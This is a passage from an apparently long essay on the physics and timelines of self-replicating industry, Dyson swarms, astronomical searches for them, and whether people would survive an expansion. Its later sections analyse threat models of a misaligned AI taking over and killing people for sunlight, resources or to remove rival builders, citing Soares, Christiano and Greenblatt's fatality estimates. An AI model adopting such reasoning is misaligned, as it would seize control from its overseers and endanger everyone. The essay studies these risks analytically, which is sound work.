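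Freitas concluded that watchful authorities could detect any such outbreak early. Machines that replicated quickly would show up as hot spots on infrared satellite images, while slower ones would leave years to find them by sampling soil, air and water. Defenders could also stockpile large numbers of defensive machines in advance, and disabling a complicated machine takes less energy than building one. He thought an accident very unlikely, because designing machines able to digest every kind of living thing would take a long, deliberate effort.

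This reassurance depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. If machines wasted only a thousandth as much energy, the last doubling could happen in about 17 minutes without boiling the Earth's water. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and pointed out that living cells are far less efficient even after billions of years of evolution.

Another of his scenarios also leaves very little time. He imagined airborne machines that would use sunlight to build copies of themselves from carbon dioxide, and calculated that they could darken the whole sky in two days. The sky would go from a 1 percent dimming, which instruments of the time could measure, to complete darkness in only about three and a half hours. Sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning, but someone would have to install them around the world first.

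In a mailing-list reply titled *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, Peter McCluskey (2000) objected that the machines would not need to convert everything they killed. They could turn a tenth of the local plants and animals into copies of themselves, then chop up the rest and store it to digest later. Destruction could then spread about ten times as fast as Freitas's heat limit suggests. The machines could also carry heat away from the advancing edge to places they had already stripped. McCluskey thought the calculation should start from the minimum energy needed to kill living things, which is much less than that needed to rebuild them as machines.

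He also doubted that detection was the hard part. Doctors identified AIDS, and fire crews usually see wildfires early, but the disease and the fires can still do enormous damage. The technology for containing such machines may not improve faster than the technology for making them.

McCluskey's objections seem right, and they weaken Freitas's conclusion about safety but not his physics. The heat limit applies to the complete conversion of living matter, and people could be dead well before that. Tenfold faster spread would reduce 20 months to two, which might still be enough time to notice the outbreak but would leave much less time to design a defence.

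Burning all the living matter on Earth would release about 10²³ joules, which the Earth receives from the Sun in about a week. An AI system seeking energy would gain far more from the land that plants occupy and the sunlight that falls on it.

### Would an AI boil the oceans?

People sometimes warn that an advanced AI would "boil the oceans". This is physically possible. Heating all the seawater on Earth to 100 °C and turning it into steam would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules. Fossil fuels contain far less energy than that, but seawater contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that can fuel fusion reactions. Fusing all of it would release thousands of times the energy needed. Nobody has yet built a commercial fusion plant, so the warning assumes that the AI, or people, would first learn how to do so.

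Boiling the oceans would also take a lot of time or a lot more growth. An industry that used as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth, thirteen doublings from now, would need nearly 700 years to boil them, even if all its heat went into the water. If industry could somehow keep doubling its power use every year, it would release enough heat to boil them about 22 years from now, when it would be producing around 150,000 watts per square metre. Without the sea to absorb that heat, the surface would have to reach about 1,000 °C to radiate it away, which is hot enough to melt aluminium.

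The literal claim therefore describes conditions far more extreme than those needed to kill people. It is much more plausible as shorthand for making the Earth too hot to live on, because that could happen after nine or ten doublings and would not require fusion if solar panels covered enough of the land.

Whether a system would choose to overheat the Earth depends on its alternatives. A patient system would lose very little by expanding in space instead, where sunlight is plentiful and machines don't heat the Earth. Suppose industry on Earth stopped growing at the 6 K threshold, and machines in space started at a thousandth of its size. They would catch up after ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year, or ten months at one a month. Overheating the Earth would allow only about five more doublings before heat stopped growth there anyway, while the Sun's whole output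 is 44 doublings away.

But a system with an open-ended goal that placed no value on people or oceans would avoid even a small loss by using the Earth and space together, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares found in their model of separate regions. It would stop heating the Earth only when the heat began to damage its own machines or when the extra production was no longer worth the resources it required. Competition would make restraint harder even for a system that placed some value on the oceans, because five extra doublings would give a rival 32 times as much power, and the rival might win before any industry in space had caught up.

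## Using the Solar System and reaching other stars

Industry that reached the heat limit on Earth would still have almost all of the Sun's output left to use. The best-known estimate of how fast machines could capture it comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. To study why nobody from another galaxy has ever come here, they worked out how hard it would be for people to reach other galaxies. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task that people can.

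### Taking Mercury apart

A Dyson swarm needs an enormous surface, but it can be thin. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over that sphere, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Mirrors could be far thinner. They would focus sunlight onto engines or solar cells, which could beam the power elsewhere.

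Lifting all of Mercury's matter against its own gravity would take 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, or about 80 minutes of the Sun's entire output. The machines would begin with almost none of that, so each batch of collectors would have to power the mining for the next. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that:

- the first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury;
- a third of the sunlight that hits a collector reaches Mercury as useful power;
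- a tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, and the rest goes into refining it or is lost;
- half of the material is suitable for collectors;
- it takes five years to turn material into collectors and place them in orbit.

With these numbers, the first square kilometre of collectors would lift enough material in five years for nearly 700 more. Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its material would be removed in the last four years. The final collectors would need another five years of processing, so the complete swarm would take about 36 years.

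*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) describes a different design, which uses Mars as a base and simple mirrors as satellites. Building it would take a similar time, roughly fifty years. Either swarm could darken the Earth unless its builders left a gap for sunlight.

### What the 31 years depends on

Armstrong and Sandberg say the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop works. A simplified version of their model uses the average energy needed to lift a kilogram. It gives 33 years under their assumptions and makes it easy to change those assumptions one at a time.

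| Assumption changed | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|
| None | 33 years |
| First array is one square metre, a millionth of the size | 46 years |
| Collectors deliver a tenth as much power | 52 years |
| Processing takes 1 year | 9 years |
| Processing takes 10 years | 58 years |
| Processing takes 50 years | 226 years |

As with growth on Earth, the starting size matters much less than the doubling time, which here depends heavily on how long processing takes. With the original five-year processing time, the power supply eventually doubles about every eight months. That matches the slower end of Binder's estimate for lean industry on Earth, where mines, roads and suppliers already exist.

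The calculation also includes only the collectors. The mines, refineries and launchers would have to multiply just as fast, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume they would. In the final year of construction, the launchers would have to remove about two-thirds of a planet's mass.

Heat would be a problem here too. Armstrong and Sandberg worry about how to cool Mercury's core, but don't quantify the problem. Suppose all the refining happens in orbit and the launchers waste only a tenth of the energy they use. In the final year, that waste would heat Mercury's surface to more than 5,000 °C, almost as hot as the surface of the Sun. If the machines could tolerate only about 700 °C, the planet would need more than a thousand years to radiate the heat away. Better launchers, huge radiators, or mining asteroids instead, which have much weaker gravity, would shorten this.

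So dismantling the whole planet would probably take more than 31 years. But in the simplified model, heat starts to limit the launchers only after about 26 years. By then, the collectors would supply about 20 million times as much power as humanity uses today.

### Probes to other galaxies

In the second half of the paper, Armstrong and Sandberg describe using that power to launch probes directly at every reachable galaxy, instead of hopping from star to star. Each probe carries a replicator, a small machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds whatever it needs, including more probes. Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, accelerate the probes, so each one needs a rocket only to slow down on arrival.

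The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, and slow probes never catch up with the furthest ones.

| Launch speed | Rocket for slowing down | Mass of one probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches, 30-gram replicator | Same, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
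| 80% of light speed | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.13 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4,390 years |

The times assume that the whole swarm does nothing else. The six hours in the title come from the fusion case.

The 30-gram replicator is a guess inspired by acorns, which weigh as little as a gram and can grow into trees that produce more acorns. The upper figure of 500 tonnes comes from a probe Freitas designed in 1980, which relied on much more conventional technology. Even the longest time in the table is short compared with the billions of years the probes would spend travelling.

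Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rockets and dust the weakest. A rocket has to carry the fuel that slows down the rest of its fuel, so its starting mass grows exponentially as the fuel gets worse. If fission released half as much usable energy per kilogram as they assume, the 35-tonne probe would have to be about 300 times heavier. Dust is as bad. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits like a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

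R = e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For the most distant galaxies R is about 31, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dust it would be 31 multiplied by itself ten times, or nearly a million billion probes per galaxy.

These weaknesses affect travel between galaxies much more than the swarm. A system could capture most of the Sun's output without ever solving them.

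### Factories that copy themselves

All of this depends on self-replicating systems. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in theory how a machine could copy itself without containing an endless series of plans within plans. His machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a written description specifies, and a copier, which duplicates the description without interpreting it. The constructor builds a new machine, and the copier gives it a copy of the description. Living cells use DNA in much the same way.

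Von Neumann's most detailed design for a self-replicating machine was a pattern on a mathematical grid, so it did not address how a physical machine would find materials such as iron or deal with parts wearing out.

In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a lunar factory that could copy itself. A seed of about 100 tonnes would mine the Moon's soil, make parts and assemble a second factory in roughly a year. The designers thought the factory could make 90 to 96 percent of its own mass. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamins", light parts that are hard to make, such as microchips, bearings and precision instruments.

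Engineers call this fraction closure. At 96 percent closure, each new 100-tonne factory would still need four tonnes from Earth. The total needed from Earth would be about 4,000 tonnes after ten doublings and about four million after twenty. The number of lunar factories could then grow only as fast as Earth could supply them.

Later work has concentrated on those last few percent. The engineer Alex Ellery has proposed making electric motors from lunar metals and replacing microchips with vacuum tubes, which are bulky and slow but much easier to manufacture. Ellery thinks 3D printing and robotics are making self-replication more realistic, according to Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026). Nobody has yet built a system that turns raw rock into a complete working copy of itself.

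Another way to close the gap is to launch an entire chip industry. That would make the seed much heavier, but the calculation for Mercury suggests that changing the seed's mass shifts the timetable by only a few years. Making the industry run without people would be harder.

### Plans in 2026

Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, describes the commercial plans second-hand. In March 2026 SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced a chip factory in Texas meant to produce a terawatt of AI computing hardware a year, about 80 percent of it for use in orbit. In June SpaceX unveiled a satellite with about 120 kilowatts of computing power, ahead of an application to US regulators for a constellation of up to a million satellites. Google, Amazon and Blue Origin also plan orbital computing.

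SpaceX's long-range vision also includes factories and an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon. The factories would make solar panels and radiators, and the launcher would send 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space each year. Ivliev treats these as ambitions rather than forecasts, and notes doubts about chip supply, launches, debris and cost.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that people have put 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels in space. These panels produce about 40 million watts of waste heat, which is 19 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the Sun's output. A million of the SpaceX satellites would use about 120 billion watts, still more than 15 orders of magnitude below the Sun's output. A year's production under the lunar plan would be nearly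 12 orders of magnitude below it.

These satellites would not copy themselves, so their number would depend on factories and rockets on Earth. The lunar factories would be the first step towards the Mercury scheme if they made a large share of their own equipment. That scheme starts with a one-square-kilometre array, which is only about ten times the area of everything now in orbit. A government with enough money could probably build one. Space law barely addresses who may dismantle a planet.

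### Looking for Dyson swarms

If runaway expansion were common, astronomers should be able to see its heat. A collector at about room temperature radiates mostly infrared light with a wavelength near 10 micrometres, where an ordinary star is faint. A star surrounded by a partial swarm of these collectors would therefore look slightly dimmer than normal in visible light and much brighter than normal in the infrared.

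Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, looked for this pattern in about five million stars within 1,000 light years. They found seven candidates, all small red stars, whose infrared light is consistent with swarms that capture 7 to 17 percent of their light. Dust around a young star can produce the same pattern, but Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, found that the seven looked like ordinary mature stars. They also added three similar candidates.

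Follow-up studies then began to rule out the candidates. WISE, the infrared satellite used in the search, has too little resolution at these wavelengths to separate a star from a galaxy almost directly behind it. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, observed two of the stars with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope and found a dusty galaxy behind each. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the others using older images and radio surveys.

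| Candidates | What astronomers found |
|---|---|
| D and E | A background galaxy behind each, seen by the Webb telescope |
| G | A background galaxy with an active black hole, confirmed by radio telescopes |
| B and C | Strong signs of a background object |
| A | A radio source that suggests a background galaxy |
| H and J | Marginal signs of a background object |
| F and I | No clear sign yet |

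Candidates F and I are not very promising. The same archival checks found no obvious problem with D or E, but the Webb telescope later found galaxies behind both.

The original team had considered this kind of accident and thought it would explain only a few candidates. About 12 stars in a million should have a suitably bright infrared galaxy close behind them. The team applied that rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer infrared wavelengths and got two or three cases. But as Zackrisson and colleagues point out, some of those stars may have been detected only because a galaxy was adding to their light. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. That number is too high, since other checks would have removed many of them, but there could easily still be ten false alarms.

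### Looking for whole galaxies of them

A single swarm in another galaxy would be much too faint for these surveys. A civilization or machine that spread from star to star would be easier to find, because crossing a galaxy takes a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Curtis and colleagues estimate that the crossing would take 1 million to 100 million years, even for ships travelling at a hundredth or a thousandth of the speed of light. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) concludes that most galaxies should be either unsettled or settled throughout.

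That project searched about 100,000 objects in the WISE survey and found no convincing case, but it could rule out only the use of more than 50 to 80 percent of a galaxy's starlight. In 2016 the astronomer Brian Lacki looked for galaxies completely enclosed by very cold machinery and found none among roughly three million.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set limits on waste heat from technology in 19,617 galaxies. If a search of N galaxies finds no cases but would have detected a real one, the true share is probably below 3/N. They calculate that no more than about one nearby galaxy in 6,000 could be turning a fifth of a typical galaxy's starlight into waste heat at room temperature.

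Curtis and colleagues think this method is too crude. It sets an upper limit on how much of the infrared light could be artificial without estimating how much comes from stars and dust. It also excludes galaxies that appear to contain an active black hole or a burst of star formation, though a galaxy full of swarms might look the same. Huang and colleagues had found that including those galaxies barely changed their results.

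Curtis and colleagues examined only 129 galaxies, but much more carefully. Because swarms dim starlight as well as adding infrared, the team fitted each galaxy's light across 24 wavelength bands. They tested the method by adding artificial swarm signals to the data and trying to recover them. In old, quiet galaxies, they could detect swarms capturing only 4 or 5 percent of the starlight, but in dusty spirals like the Milky Way, a swarm had to capture about 20 percent to be detectable. None of the 129 galaxies showed signs of a swarm. Because the sample was small, up to 2.6 percent of galaxies could still have swarms capturing a quarter of their light.

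So galaxies where civilisations capture a large share of the starlight and radiate it as warm infrared are rare or absent nearby. Lower levels of use are much harder to rule out. If an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, used the same method to look for humans, they would confidently detect them only after humans had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light years of the Sun.

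### Colder or quieter machines

Expansion might also look different from what these searches assume. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that machines built for efficient computing would run much colder, because computing can use less energy at lower temperatures. Their heat would then appear at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and radio. But a radiator at 30 kelvin needs 10,000 times the area of one at 300 kelvin to shed the same heat, so builders short of material would keep their machines warm and detectable.

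Ivliev expects successful expansion to be deliberately quiet. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at one percent of light speed carries about as much energy as a square kilometre of solar collectors near the Earth receives in nine hours. A civilization could send one to each of the 10,000 or so nearest stars without using much of its own star's light. Quiet expansion might suit a system whose goal can be satisfied, such as collecting information or keeping a backup. A system with an open-ended goal would have little reason to leave so much starlight unused, so the heat searches are a good test of the expansion that the runaway argument predicts.

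Deliberate hiding is harder to exclude. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) concludes that either technological civilizations have been rare in our galaxy's history or they are hiding from us. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than 2.5 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago, which makes the silence more puzzling. For hiding to explain it, every group able to launch such probes would have to hide, including any that wanted to escape from the rest.

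### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which expanding civilizations exist but we can't see them yet. In this model, a civilization is "grabby" if it spreads quickly, visibly changes the space it controls, lasts, and prevents others like us from arising there.

Hanson and colleagues start from the observation that humanity seems early. If intelligent life requires n very unlikely steps, the chance of completing them all rises with the nth power of the time available. For n = 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many small stars will shine far longer than the Sun, so most intelligent life ought to appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that grabby civilizations will eventually fill the universe,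 so any civilization that arises independently has to do so before then.

The model has three numbers, each fitted to something we can observe:

- the power n, from the history of life on Earth;
- how often grabby civilizations appear, from the assumption that our own date is typical of when they start;
- how fast they expand, from the fact that we don't see any.

The last inference follows from timing. Light from a civilization a billion light years away takes a billion years to arrive. If the civilization expands at half the speed of light, it takes two billion years to arrive, so observers have a billion years in which they could see it coming. At 99 percent of light speed, they have only about ten million years. Most observers in a universe of very fast expanders would therefore see no sign of them.

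Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that we would meet one in 200 million to two billion years. Their model is fitted to a single inhabited planet, so these estimates are less certain than their precision suggests. The case for a deadline weakens considerably if planets around small, long-lived stars are usually uninhabitable and intelligent life takes only one or two hard steps. The timing argument is more robust, and it makes an empty sky weaker evidence against distant fast expansion than it first appears.

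### Why an empty sky doesn't protect the Earth

What astronomers observe depends on two things multiplied together:

visible expanders = civilizations that reach our stage × share of them that expand

The searches limit the left-hand side. If a million civilizations like ours had arisen where we could see the results, finding no expansion would mean that almost none of them produce it. If none had arisen, we could learn nothing from the searches about what happens to a civilization at our stage. Nobody has an independent count of civilizations, so it is very hard to tell whether civilizations like ours are rare or rarely produce expansion.

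Advanced AI could explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations if it destroys its makers and then stops. Ivliev cites Michael Garrett's proposal that such AI may end civilizations before they settle other planets. Frequent runaway expansion fits the lack of signs much less well, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then expanded would be just as visible as its makers would have been.

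Seeing no sign of other civilizations should still somewhat lower one's estimate of the probability that civilizations usually expand. Suppose someone is undecided about whether civilizations are common or extremely rare, and about whether they usually expand or almost never do, and gives the four combinations equal odds. The lack of any sign rules out only the combination in which civilizations are common and usually expand. Civilizations usually expand in one of the three remaining combinations, so the estimate falls from a half to a third. Someone who was already confident that civilizations are extremely rare would barely change their estimate.

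## Whether people would survive the expansion

An industry could use a billion times as much energy as humanity does now without killing anyone, provided it didn't heat the Earth, mine it or block its sunlight. Whether people survived would depend on where the industry grew, how fast, and whether whoever or whatever controlled it placed any value on their lives.

### What could kill people

| Cause of death | What it requires | What could prevent it |
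|---|---|---|
| Waste heat | About ten doublings of energy use on the Earth itself | Moving industry into space |
| Lost sunlight | A swarm that blocks most of the light on its way to the Earth | A gap in the swarm, or artificial light for crops |
| Loss of land, water or breathable air | Industry that spreads over farmland or alters the atmosphere | Reserves that industry leaves alone |
| War during a takeover | People or rival AI systems that can still fight back | A takeover too gradual or too one-sided for a war |
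| Deliberate removal of possible rivals | A system that regards people as a lasting threat | Cheap and reliable surveillance |

The first three are side effects of growth. At the pace of the simplified Mercury model, a swarm would go from blocking 1 percent of the Earth's sunlight to blocking all of it in about four and a half years. Plants would then be unable to grow, even if the Earth didn't freeze. The collectors would give off most of the energy they absorb as infrared light. Some of that light would warm the planet, but plants can't grow on it. War and deliberate killing could come much earlier, before any large expansion.

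Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even an AI would not find it easy. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarizes the research behind his article, which found that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to cause, and that pandemics were a more likely route than nuclear war or climate change. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that once people had lost control, an AI would not need to hurry, since it could have billions of years to kill any survivors. This reply is persuasive for runaway industry, because a completed swarm would leave survivors no sunlight for farming, whereas survivors of a nuclear war could hope to farm again.

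### The price of a little sunlight

Some supporters of faster AI development argue that superintelligent machines would leave the Earth alone because the Solar System has so much else to offer. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) compares this to expecting the businessman Bernard Arnault to send you $77 because he has $170 billion. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and $77 is about the same share of Arnault's fortune. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that didn't care about people would take the Earth's sunlight too, because it would do slightly worse without it.

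An AI that cared about people could keep them alive even with only the Solar System's resources. Yudkowsky points out that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food would take much more, since plants store only a small part of the light they receive, but that would still be a tiny part of the Sun's output.

People might not be able to get the sunlight they need by trading for it. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours of work to supply itself with hot dogs and buns, and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45. But the example leaves out the option of taking the other country's land, which might save the stronger country more than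 an hour. People's work might also be worth less than the sunlight they need, just as horses could still do useful work after the invention of the car, but often not enough to pay for their hay.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that Arnault has given away roughly $100 million. One added that people would be asking to keep something they already had, and that Arnault would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. Another answered that a superintelligence might have many other claims to consider, including those of earlier AI models, and no reason to put people first. These replies are all about what the AI would value, and they do not rebut Yudkowsky's narrower point about the size of the Solar System.

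### How large a gap the Earth would need

The figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ comes from dividing the area of the Earth's disc by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance:

(6.37 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4 × (1.50 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

A gap in a swarm would have to be much larger than this suggests, because the Sun is also a disc, and light travels to the Earth from every part of it. Yudkowsky does not work out the size of the gap, but it takes only a little geometry. Draw a straight line from the edge of the Sun to the same edge of the Earth. Mercury's average distance is 0.387 of the way along, where the line is this far from the centre:

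0.613 × 696,000 km + 0.387 × 6,370 km ≈ 429,000 km

A round hole of that radius in a sphere with a radius of 57.9 million kilometres takes up

429,000² ÷ (4 × 57,900,000²) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

of the sphere, or one part in about 73,000. The Earth moves, so a swarm that couldn't open and close a hole would need a gap all the way around the Earth's path. The share of the sphere in such a band is its half-width divided by the sphere's radius:

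429,000 ÷ 57,900,000 ≈ 0.0074

or about 0.7 percent. In terms of Arnault's fortune, the hole would cost $2.3 million and the band $1.3 billion.

Treating the Sun as a point gives much smaller gaps, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere for the hole and 4 × 10⁻⁵ for the band. Through a hole that small, someone on Earth would see only about a 30,000th of the Sun's face, and Earth would be almost dark.

The builders could recover most of the loss, because nearly all the light that passed through the larger hole would miss the Earth and collectors further out could catch it. The net loss could then fall towards Yudkowsky's figure, though the builders would also have to make the extra collectors. An empty band would be difficult to maintain, because everything that orbits the Sun freely crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. Collectors would have to turn edge-on as they passed in front of the Earth.

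Another option is to build outside the Earth's orbit. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) finds that only a sphere of solar cells extending beyond the Earth's orbit would let life here continue, though it would still warm the planet. A partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun could supply 4 percent of the Sun's power as electricity while warming the Earth by less than 3 K. Building it would take 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, about 40 percent of Mercury's mass. Stopping at 4 percent would mean giving up the last four or five of the 44 doublings.

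### Soares on indifference

Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a truly indifferent AI would have several sufficient reasons to kill people. One is that living things contain energy. He recalled, without checking, that burning the living things on a square metre releases about ten times the energy that the same area receives from sunlight in a day. That roughly agrees with the figure of a week's sunlight for all living matter. The amount is small, but an indifferent AI would still take it if collecting it were worthwhile. Even if the AI left living things alone, they would die if it enclosed the Sun.

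Soares's other reason doesn't depend on resources. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Soares thought the first would find it easier to kill people than to watch them forever or make every factory safe from whatever they built next.

Soares also considered the comparison with animals. People keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's atoms into something more useful, and they keep horses because some people like them. A sufficiently advanced AI could turn a person's atoms into a better worker or trading partner, so only affection would still protect people. Soares expected that giving an AI even a little of the right kind of concern would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, which is to make an AI's goals match what people intend.

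### A month's delay

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that he thought an AI takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, not 99 percent. He argued that killing everyone might gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a very faint preference for keeping people alive would be enough for it to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and honouring gods they doubt exist. Christiano saw no reason to be confident that an AI would lack such a preference, since training would probably leave its preferences messy.

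An AI that expected to settle other galaxies would mainly lose time by sparing people. Leaving them the entire Sun would mean giving up one star out of hundreds of billions of billions. Delay matters because the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year. But the journeys take billions of years, so a year's delay would lose the AI very roughly one part in several billion of the galaxies it could reach. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

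Carl Shulman, who has also written about advanced AI, agreed with Christiano. In response to the worry about rivals, he argued that an AI civilization could run several superintelligent guards for every living person, using little energy even compared with the energy in that person's food. This considerably weakens Soares's argument about rivals once an AI has won, but it gives little reason to expect people to survive the takeover itself, when the AI doesn't yet have the guards.

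Delay would also lose an AI little only if it had no rivals. If industry doubled every two weeks, an AI that paused for a month would fall behind a previously equal rival, which would now be more than four times its size. Christiano therefore considered conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A head start of a few days could determine which system gets the resources, even though it adds almost nothing to the total that all the systems eventually get.

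### Greenblatt's estimates

Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives an overall guess that if misaligned AI took over, about half of all living people would die and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent.

He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He allows about a 20 percent chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI might be impatient, be caught in a race, or never get round to something so unimportant to it. That leaves roughly a 70 percent chance that the motive exists and is enough. After some adjustments, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15 percent. He adds about 5 percent for killing during the takeover, and 4 percent for an AI that wants people dead or wants to change them beyond recognition. If extinction doesn't happen, he expects about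 35 percent of people to die on average.

Greenblatt calls *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and his estimates have changed, so his reasoning is more useful than the figures. In 2023 he gave a one in three chance that a takeover would kill literally everyone, and he later lowered it. In the discussion of the notes, he became more pessimistic again, giving about a 35 percent chance that industrial expansion would kill most people and a 25 percent chance of something effectively like extinction.

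His estimates also cover many kinds of misaligned AI, including some whose goals give them little reason to expand. The runaway argument assumes an AI with an open-ended goal, and anyone who shares that assumption should expect more deaths than his average.

### What "caring a little" means

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's wealth on it. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will buy only peaches, rather than buying apples 1 percent of the time.

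Two simple goals show how much depends on this. Let R be all the resources an AI could acquire, and c the share it would lose by sparing people. Suppose its utility is R, plus a bonus v if people live. It spares them only if

v > c × R

Armstrong and Sandberg counted about four billion galaxies within reach, so if c is a billionth, people's survival has to be worth more to the AI than four galaxies. Now suppose its utility is the logarithm of R, plus a bonus w if people live. It spares them if

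w > −ln(1 − c) ≈ c

so a bonus of about a billionth is enough, however many galaxies there are. The first AI becomes less likely to spare people as it discovers more to own, while the second doesn't.

Greenblatt accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep people alive. But he thinks AI might instead respect the wishes of beings that already exist, as people often do. He suggests that even fairly strict utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answer that he is generalizing from a single example, since humans are the only minds of this kind that anyone has observed, and that evolution shaped humans very differently from how developers train AI. But today's models learn from human writing and from training that rewards considerate behaviour. Neither side has evidence about how much concern for people's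 wishes would remain in a system far more capable than people.

### Payment from elsewhere

An AI might also spare people to gain a reward. It could meet aliens who valued people and would offer something in exchange for them. It could also suspect that it was in a simulation run by someone who wanted to see how it would treat weaker beings. Some philosophers also propose acausal trade, in which two parties who never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. Greenblatt attributes perhaps 60 percent of the chance of slight concern to these kinds of trade, and the rest to the AI's own preferences.

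Soares found it plausible that an AI would store records of people's brains and sell them to aliens, but he considered some of the arguments for acausal cooperation confused. Other critics pointed out that a buyer who wanted people free and happy would have to outbid everyone with other plans, such as a collector who might prefer frozen specimens to a living civilization. Greenblatt himself said that depending on any of this would be "totally insane".

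An AI has a more ordinary reason to trade with people themselves while they can still resist. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that people would fight hard against being taken apart, that attacking them would make other AI systems wary of the attacker, and that their atoms are worth very little when rock is plentiful. These reasons could restrain an AI among equals that enforce shared rules, but not one that had no peers and could kill everyone without a fight.

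### Concern that people would not want

Even an AI with some concern for people might not leave them alone. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an AI's preferences could be slightly human-like in many ways, most of which don't lead to a slightly nice future for humanity. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human kindness depends on many details, and that a very different mind that filled them in differently would probably end up with something people wouldn't recognize as kindness. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and then redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer.

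Greenblatt's estimates suggest that the cheapest ways of keeping people alive are also the ones they would like least.

| What the AI preserves | Rough cost, as a share of everything it could reach | Result for people |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's surface and climate | Under a billionth | They could live much as they do now |
| People in shelters | Less than preserving the Earth | They survive, but the planet around them is ruined |
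| Scans of people's brains, run as computer programs | Perhaps a trillionth | They survive only if the program counts as the person |

Many people would regard a forced brain scan as death. Greenblatt counts it as death unless the person would accept it after reflection. An AI might also store the scans and never run them, which he agrees would be the same as killing everyone.

Some critics worry more about fates worse than death, such as an AI keeping people in a form that it finds pleasing but they would find horrible. A milder possibility is that it would keep people as pets. One reader asked how a society could protect dogs' property when no dog could tell whether a sale was fair. People dealing with a superintelligence could be in the same position, and might soon lose whatever it had agreed to let them own.

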